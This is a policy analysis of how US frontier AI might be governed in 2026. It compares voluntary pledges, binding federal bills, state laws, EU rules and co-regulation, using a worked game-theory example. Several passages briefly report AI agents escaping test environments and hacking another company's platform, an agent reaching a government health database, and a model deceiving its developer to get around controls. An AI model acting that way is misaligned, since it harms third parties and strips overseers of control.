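Investors may not reward caution either. According to Basu, Altman has said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The remark suggests that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though he may simply have wanted to finish the safety work first.

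### Where supporters differ

According to Basu, Sacks treats the accord as having achieved its goal. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

Few of the companies' leaders went that far. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start and said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said "we are going to need more over time". These remarks make the signatures poor evidence that the developers consider voluntary cooperation sufficient, though they are not demands for binding law, since "more" could mean further voluntary steps.

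The signatories also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Huang pressed Amodei at the White House over his warnings about AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Someone who thinks the worst risks are remote can accept a loose promise more easily than someone who takes them seriously. Amodei signed the same document as Huang and said afterwards that by working with the president "we can win safely", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

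Londoño calls the accord a path toward "a self-regulation standard" and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, favours regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reports. Under that approach, binding rules could govern AI in medicine or banking, with no special rules for the general-purpose models it is built on.

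### What has to be true

The case rests on several claims that evidence can support or undermine:

- Companies keep safety promises that cost them money or time, even when nobody can force them to.
- Government testers find serious problems with the access that companies choose to give them, and the companies fix those problems.
- Developers report their own incidents quickly and fully without a legal duty.
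- The government's testers have enough money, skill and independence to notice when cooperation is failing.
- Binding rules would cost enough to help Chinese developers or shut out small American ones.
- Customers, insurers and courts punish carelessness early enough to prevent the worst harm.

The case depends more on the claim that companies will keep their promises than on the claim that binding rules are expensive. Supporters could still argue that inexpensive rules were unnecessary, but their case would fail if companies routinely dropped their promises whenever a launch was at stake, even if costs elsewhere were low.

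## The case for binding duties

The case for binding duties applies even to honest developers, because careful testing takes time and a company that means its safety promise can still break it when a rival that skips testing can launch first. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Her claim about other industries is too sweeping, since the largest American investment banks took part in a supervision programme they were free to leave in the years before the 2008 crisis. But her main point is about whom the public should have to trust, and she wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise".

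In September 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories called companies' recent transparency commitments "a step forward" but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits.

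### What a company gains by skipping a test

Competition can leave a careful firm worse off. In a simple example, two firms are each about to launch a model. If both test properly, each earns 10. If neither does, each earns 6, perhaps because accidents drive customers away from the whole industry. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and earns 12, while the firm that tested earns 4.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
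|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Firm A skips | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test their models. If B tests, A earns 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. A earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, so each developer still earns more by skipping.

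A penalty changes the firms' incentives. Suppose a regulator always catches a firm that skips testing and fines it 3. Skipping now earns the firm 9 instead of 12 if the other firm tests, and 3 instead of 6 if it doesn't. Testing earns more in both cases, and any certain penalty above 2 has the same effect. Both firms then test, neither pays the fine, and each earns 4 more than it would have without the law.

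A developer could therefore sensibly ask for regulation, as long as it also applies to its rivals. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require outside reviews of AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". A firm in the example would want the same, but Pusateri was responding to Florida's attempt to restrict OpenAI alone, which gave the company a more immediate reason to say it.

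The fine has to be larger when it isn't certain. If the regulator catches only one skipper in four, the fine has to exceed 8 to have the same average effect as a certain one. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is more than the 12 the skipper earned. A regulator with too few inspectors can't keep compensating by raising fines, because at some point the company can't pay.

### What changes when the firms meet again

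Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reasonably reply that developers release one model after another, so a firm that skips its tests today will face the same rival next time, and the rival may retaliate.

Suppose each firm tests for as long as the other does. If one skips, the other finds out after one round and never tests again. The firm that skips gains 2 in the first round, but in every later round it earns 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. Let *d* be the value today of 1 earned in the next round, which is higher the more the firm cares about the future. The later losses are then worth 4*d* + 4*d*² + 4*d*³ + …, which equals 4*d*/(1 − *d*). The firm does at least as well by testing if this total is at least 2, which happens when *d* is one third or more.

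Now suppose the rival needs two rounds to find out. The skipper gains 2 in each of those rounds, and its losses start one round later. Testing is then worthwhile only if 4*d*²/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2 + 2*d*, which simplifies to *d*² ≥ 1/3, so *d* must be about 0.58 or more. If the rival needs three rounds, *d* must be about 0.69 or more.

An ordinary business could easily meet these thresholds. A firm that values the next round at 95% of the present one would keep testing even if its rival needed 21 rounds to detect that it had stopped. On these numbers, the first version of the argument, which assumes a single round, greatly overstates the need for law. Whether this reply works for AI depends on several assumptions.

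The most doubtful assumption is that the next round will be worth about as much as this one. *d* has to include the chance that the race is still open. If a firm thinks there is a 70% chance that the present round will decide who leads for good, *d* cannot be above 0.3, and the promise fails even with quick discovery. Developers do talk in roughly these terms. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) points out that the companies expect AI to start improving itself soon. A company that believes this has a reason to treat the next launch as decisive.

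The return from being the only one to skip also matters. If it were 20 instead of 12, *d* would have to be at least 0.71, and a penalty that was certain to be imposed would have to exceed 10.

Discovering that a rival has cut its testing is also harder than in the example, where a firm either tests or does not. According to the complaint, OpenAI took days to notice that hundreds of its own agents had escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. That delay was short compared with the life of a model, but the incident had a victim who could complain. If a company cut its biological testing from six weeks to two, its rivals might never know. Cooperation can also end by mistake, if a firm wrongly concludes that a careful competitor has skipped testing and stops its own for good.

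Repeated play can only sustain promises that the firms want kept. In the example, both firms are better off when both test than when neither does. If accidents mostly harmed outsiders, each firm might earn 11 when neither tests, and the threat to stop testing would not deter either of them. Even in the original example, retaliation means that a second company releases untested models, which is bad for the public.

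Binding law therefore has a larger advantage where a single launch could decide which company wins the race, where outsiders can't see the testing, or where the public bears most of the harm. The law may not always need large fines. A duty to publish test results would help rivals and customers find out sooner if a company broke its promise, and in the example, earlier discovery alone can be enough to make a company keep its promise.

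### Promises that companies can rewrite or never make

A company that no longer likes a promise can withdraw it or, as under the Seoul commitments, revise it. It can also reinterpret the promise without changing the wording. Under the 2023 pledges, a company that judged its new model to be only level with the industry's best could have skipped the promised tests before release without breaking its pledge.

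Companies also look for convenient readings of statutes, but a regulator or a judge decides whether those readings are right. A statute is also harder to undo than a pledge or a presidential order. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty by revoking an executive order. If the duty had been in a statute, he would have needed a vote in Congress to repeal it, though he could still have enforced it weakly.

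Some companies may never make voluntary commitments. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies should be required for "all companies, not simply those who agree to do so". He adds that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it".

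The two-firm example supports Schiff. If B will never test, A earns 4 by testing and 6 by skipping, and A has no future cooperation to lose. One reckless firm can therefore lead a careful one to stop testing. In practice, declining to join an agreement is weak evidence of recklessness, since a company such as Microsoft may stay out of one agreement and join another.

The same calculation shows a drawback of national law. Suppose B is a Chinese developer that American regulators cannot reach, and it skips testing. With a fine of 3, A earns 4 by testing and 3 by skipping, so it tests. Without the law, A would have skipped and earned 6. This loss illustrates Trump's worry about China. Schiff shares some of the concern. He wrote that the United States "cannot afford to cede ground to China", and he also opposes rules that would lock in monopolies.

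### People who never agreed to the risk

The example leaves out everyone except the two firms. A company's investors chose to take a risk in the hope of profit, and its customers accepted some risk in return for a useful product. The Australian government had agreed to no such risk before an AI agent got into one of its healthcare databases, and neither had the Philadelphia police before they received a false report from an AI model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this argument about consent when he sued OpenAI on November 15. His complaint lists both incidents and alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. People should not have to pay to protect themselves from the company's "unsafe experiments", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

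Compensation partly solves the problem for smaller harms. A developer whose model damages a library's computers can pay for the repairs. But according to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. People who suffered such harm would have had no say beforehand and might not be compensated.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". This is one person's guess about a vague outcome rather than a measured probability, but it matters for the argument from consent. If the person running a project thinks the risk to everyone else is that large, it is hard to see why that person should decide alone whether to go ahead.

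Supporters of the accord could point out that the public had some say in it, since an elected president negotiated it. Voters can hold Trump responsible for the accord, but he cannot use it to make a company do anything. Consent is also a limited argument for American law, because people in other countries bear the risk and have no vote in Congress. Delay also harms people who did not agree to it, such as patients who would have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover.

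The argument is strongest on who should decide, but it leaves the decision itself open. A legislature that examined the evidence carefully and chose to rely on voluntary testing would also have acted consistently with the argument.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models. They would also let the government block dangerous models, and would not override stronger state laws.

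| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, House Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a House Republican |
| Regulator | A new Commerce Department regulator, which in the July version is an Under Secretary for AI Security | A new Commerce Department regulator | A new Commerce Department regulator, with CAISI able to limit how fast developers advance |
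| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Trigger | In the July version, the release of a new model or a serious incident, with duties that vary with the developer's size | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to release a model or to use it inside the company |
| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders to halt a model |
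| Liability | Hashim and colleagues describe no new liability rule | Hashim and colleagues describe no new liability rule | The developer is liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties |
| Status | A revision of a bill from July | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft of December 2 |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. He wanted it to protect the public while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

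The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That version would also have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only inside the company. Trahan's revision no longer blocks stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

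The July text is also the most specific about what a developer would have to report. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

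As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of these apply even if no harm has occurred. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if no one had misused them. An earlier proposal allowed 15 days. The July version would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the companies it audits. These provisions mainly address the problem of discovery.

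MONITOR would bar the release of any advanced model without approval, so a developer could not skip the review and launch without openly breaking the law. Hashim and colleagues say that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, as in the launch of GPT-5.6. Putting that practice into law could help developers as well as the public, because Congress could set deadlines for decisions and allow appeals.

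But a licence for releases would not have stopped the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July. They were still inside the company's own test environments, so a review just before public release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act covers this case better because its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

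Jacobs also says that the SAFE AI Act can adapt as the technology changes. This reasonably answers the complaint that statutes go out of date, since Congress would write the duty and leave the tests and limits to an agency. But it would put a heavy burden on the agency. Placing skilled evaluators inside several frontier developers would presumably cost many times CAISI's current budget.

The other weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most duties would not start until the middle of 2028. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats' victory in the midterms improves their chances, though only one Republican, Maloy, formally backs any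 of the current bills. She makes the modest argument that developers "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are seeking binding limits without waiting for Congress, and on November 12 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from carrying out or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

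The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in a repeating cycle
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses humans across the board
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
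- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with public health or with people's use of their property. They say the conduct has affected them by forcing them to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

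Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs conclude that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

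These quotations make it hard for the companies to call the risk absurd, but they are weaker evidence that any particular practice is illegal. The plaintiffs' accounts of hacked systems are more concrete, and a judge could more easily order a company to stop a specific kind of intrusion than to stop making its models more capable. The broad order would also require the court to decide what counts as "more capable", a question every government that has tried to define a frontier model has struggled with. As of November 13, the day after the filing, no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

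State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued the company in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. California's suit followed in November.

Court orders, like voluntary promises, leave some competitors free. An order in the nonprofits' case would bind the developers they sued, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any company in China. The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News has reported a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so. Limits set by a regulator, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, would let American developers slow down at the same time without making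 a deal with one another.

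## The case for law built around partnership

Under co-regulation, Congress could require safety work and let developers or private bodies write most of the details. Supporters accept that detailed technical rules soon go out of date, but they also think developers should face penalties if they break their promises.

Much of the theory comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which tried to end the "intellectual stalemate" between supporters of strong state regulation and supporters of deregulation.

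### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

The book's proposal for combining the two is "enforced self-regulation", which has five parts:

1. The law makes each company write rules that fit its own business.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after public interest groups have had a chance to comment. The rules have to meet a minimum that the legislature sets.
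3. The company's own inspectors do most of the checking, while government inspectors mainly make sure that they are independent and tough enough.
4. If managers overrule the company's inspectors, the head of compliance has to tell the regulator or face prosecution.
5. A company that breaks its own approved rules breaks the law.

Braithwaite's fieldwork in the drug industry shows why a government might want a company to inspect itself. At the Australian subsidiary of one American firm, the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date. The firm's headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. Company inspectors could also set traps that government officials legally could not. One manager slipped under-strength samples into a laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them.

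These stories show that insiders can find more, but not that they will act on what they find. Ayres and Braithwaite call unwillingness to act the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation, and the fourth and fifth parts of their scheme are meant to overcome it.

### Why persuasion needs a penalty behind it

The book's best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution, then suspension of the company's licence, and finally its permanent revocation. The pyramid is widest at the base because most cases should end there. A company that starts cooperating again gets gentler treatment.

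The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic can rarely use it. If an agency can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station knows it can get away with ordinary offences. A company may also gain by stalling and bargaining, unless each delay brings a heavier penalty.

In support, the book cites a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, and hardly ever used them. This fits the theory that companies cooperate when they know what the regulator could do. But we would see the same pattern if the regulators were too friendly with the industry to act.

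In June 2026, American oversight of frontier models included little between CAISI's advice and the Commerce Department's export controls. A modest fine for a specific breach would have fallen between the two, and the state laws on frontier AI provide for such fines.

### California, New York and the European Union

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted on September 29, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail on safety and security.

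| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for a company following the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk" |
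| What the public sees | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What the government sees | From large developers, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally | The same, plus a statement naming the company's main owners and contacts | The full framework and a full report on each model |
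| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

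SB 53 requires much of what the Seoul signatories had promised. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks but some reported too little. A large developer's framework must now cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The company must review it every year. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how long testing should last.

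A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The newer bill also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, its developer might have nothing to report, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In both states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face little risk of a penalty for breaking them.

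New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The changes cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

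New York still goes further than California in two ways. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't delay it by investigating slowly. The state will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs.

Federal preemption could override both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine says they could be "prime targets" of a Trump executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. More states may pass similar laws in the meantime. Illinois had enacted an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

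The EU's Code asks for more than either state law. A developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine some of the evidence themselves. It is due by the time the model goes on sale, though the AI Office can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

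The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

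Signing the Code mainly makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the Act. The Commission checks whether a signatory follows the Code, while a company that hasn't signed has to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and model access. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But following the Code isn't conclusive proof of obeying the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time, though its duties under the Act remain.

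The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How a broken promise becomes a violation

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has $2 billion in annual revenue and a new model above the threshold. Larkfield says in its published framework that outside experts will spend six weeks testing whether each new model can help users develop biological weapons, and that it will not release the model until they finish. A rival then announces a launch. Larkfield stops the tests after two weeks, releases its model, and states in the accompanying report that it followed its framework.

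If Larkfield had made only a voluntary commitment, it would risk bad publicity. Under SB 53, it has probably broken the law twice. The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so Larkfield's promise of six weeks of testing became a legal duty, even though no statute requires that length of testing. Cutting the tests short could cost Larkfield up to $1 million. The false statement could cost another $1 million, unless Larkfield made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

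Someone still has to discover the breach. SB 53 bars Larkfield from punishing an employee whose job covers these risks for reporting it to California's attorney general. Only the attorney general can then sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

From January 2027, New York could also fine Larkfield up to $4 million for the same conduct, if a court counted the false statement as a second violation. Together, the two states could fine it at most $6 million, or 0.3% of a year's revenue. If launching four weeks early brought in an extra $40 million in profit, the fines alone would not deter Larkfield.

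A European fine could reach $60 million, which would be enough if Larkfield thought it had more than a two-in-three chance of paying the full amount. But the Commission would have to show that Larkfield had failed in its duties under the AI Act, and Larkfield's breach of its own framework might not prove that.

Under both states' laws, Larkfield could also have changed "six weeks" to "two weeks" before the launch, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. These laws can expose a company that retreats from a promise, but they do not prevent it from doing so.

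### When a company writes itself an easy rule

Supporters of binding duties object that a company can write a weak standard from the start. Larkfield could have promised only "appropriate" testing, and a court would have struggled to decide whether it had broken that promise. Making promises enforceable may even encourage companies to write vague ones, which carry less legal risk.

Ayres and Braithwaite raised this problem and admitted they had no fully satisfactory answer. They replied that companies find ways around every kind of rule, and that prosecutors often fail because general rules are complex. A short rule that a company wrote for itself may be easier to enforce. They left the question to be settled by evidence.

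Their own scheme also included the legal minimum and the regulator's power to reject weak rules, which California and New York left out. Both states only require a large developer to publish a framework that covers the listed subjects. Publication gives some protection, since journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and notice a vague one. The EU comes closer to the original idea, because the Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy that it can question.

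Approving developers' safety frameworks need not take long. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that once the process was routine, they could approve most companies' safety plans in a couple of working days. There are also far fewer frontier developers than coal mines. It would be harder to find officials who know enough about the models to recognise a weak framework.

### Licensed private verifiers

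A government could also spend less on this expertise by licensing private bodies to do the checking. Fathom, the group behind the best-known version, calls them independent verification organisations. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers choose whether to take part. A developer that passes gets a mark of trust and "legal clarity".

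According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of California's SB 813, for example, would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a weaker protection, in which a court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but an injured person can produce evidence that it did not.

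SB 813 stalled in 2025. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, and sent it to Newsom.

Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom also announced that Connecticut's legislature had approved a voluntary pilot programme. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license verifiers, and the Minnesota Legislature also has a licensing bill.

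Legal protection gives developers a reason to accept checks that no law requires, but it appeals most to the companies most likely to cause harm. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and another has a 5% chance. Full protection would save the first an average of $10 million a year and the second $50 million. The more dangerous developer can therefore afford to pay more for a certificate, and verifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient with it. The 2025 bill tried to limit this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry, report to the state every year and renew their status every three years.

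This protection would also disadvantage people harmed by a certified model. A full defence could leave them with no compensation even if the verifier had been careless. The weaker presumption seems better because it rewards a developer for passing the checks but still lets a victim show that the checks missed something.

### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessors who are financially independent of developers. It objects that the June 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

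The proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. It names four candidates: a MITRE centre, an Institute for Defense Analyses centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so the government would not have to start from nothing. Their government agreements also restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

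This would protect the assessors less from government pressure than from developer pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays them. The proposal also leaves the order's voluntary structure in place. It would become co-regulation only if a law required developers to take part.

### Whether disclosure grows into licensing

Supporters of voluntary cooperation worry that such laws could lead to stricter ones. A legislature might begin by asking for a public report, then create an office to read the reports, then let the office demand more, and finally let it refuse permission to launch.

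New York's law gives them some reason for concern. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The office decides what information the statement must contain and can consider further reporting requirements. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe how regulation can escalate for a whole industry. If self-regulation fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation and then to rules of its own. In another of their examples, the later steps are licensing and, finally, taxes on the harm that companies cause.

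Supporters of co-regulation can reply that New York's form collects owners, addresses and contacts, and that the law gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The office would need a new law to become a licensing authority. According to the theory, the government can also relax its rules when an industry behaves well, and the threat of stricter rules allows self-regulation to survive.

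So far, California and New York have moved towards lighter rules. California replaced a vetoed bill with a narrower one, and New York cut its fines by 90% before they took effect. Avoiding disclosure laws also doesn't keep the government out of launch decisions. In June 2026, the federal government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release, even though it had no such law.

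Answering one of the two objections can strengthen the other. A regulator that could reject weak frameworks would stop Larkfield from promising only "appropriate" testing, but it could also delay a launch by withholding approval. A legislature could reduce that risk by having the regulator approve each company's framework once a year rather than each new model, and by treating a framework as approved if the regulator missed a deadline.

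## What each side calls common-sense regulation, and where they disagree

Legislators and campaigners have used the phrase "common-sense regulation" for AI bills that differ on basic points, such as whether a developer is liable for harm its model causes. People who oppose most new rules describe their own position in very similar words.

### One phrase, several policies

In a 2024 press release from the California State Senate, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, called his bill SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure" that would write the largest companies' existing promises into law. Governor Newsom later vetoed it. According to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, SB 1047 would have made developers liable for harm from their models, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not.

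When Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, New York legislators Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores said that day that it showed "commonsense safeguards on advanced AI are both necessary and possible". Their statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), also promoted their own RAISE Act, which was then stricter than the version that became law.

Campaigners for SB 53 also used the phrase. Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill. In a 2025 press release from the campaign group Encode, she called SB 53 a chance to "advance commonsense AI regulations while our national leaders dither". She also praised its plan for a public cloud-computing service, which would give more people the means to build AI but would not regulate anyone.

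On the other side, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, called on November 13 for "sensible, light-touch regulation". He said the Trump administration also wanted a "light-touch approach" and noted that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. In the Washington Examiner, he wrote that a light touch still leaves the government a role, but means "avoiding rigid rules" while the technology is changing fast. Wiener had used the same label for a bill that created new liability.

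Supporters of the White House find some binding rules sensible. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal for a national AI law that would require AI platforms likely to attract children to check users' ages. PJ Media's *Trump's National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conservative commentary, called putting this requirement into law "good common sense" because most technology companies were already moving toward it.

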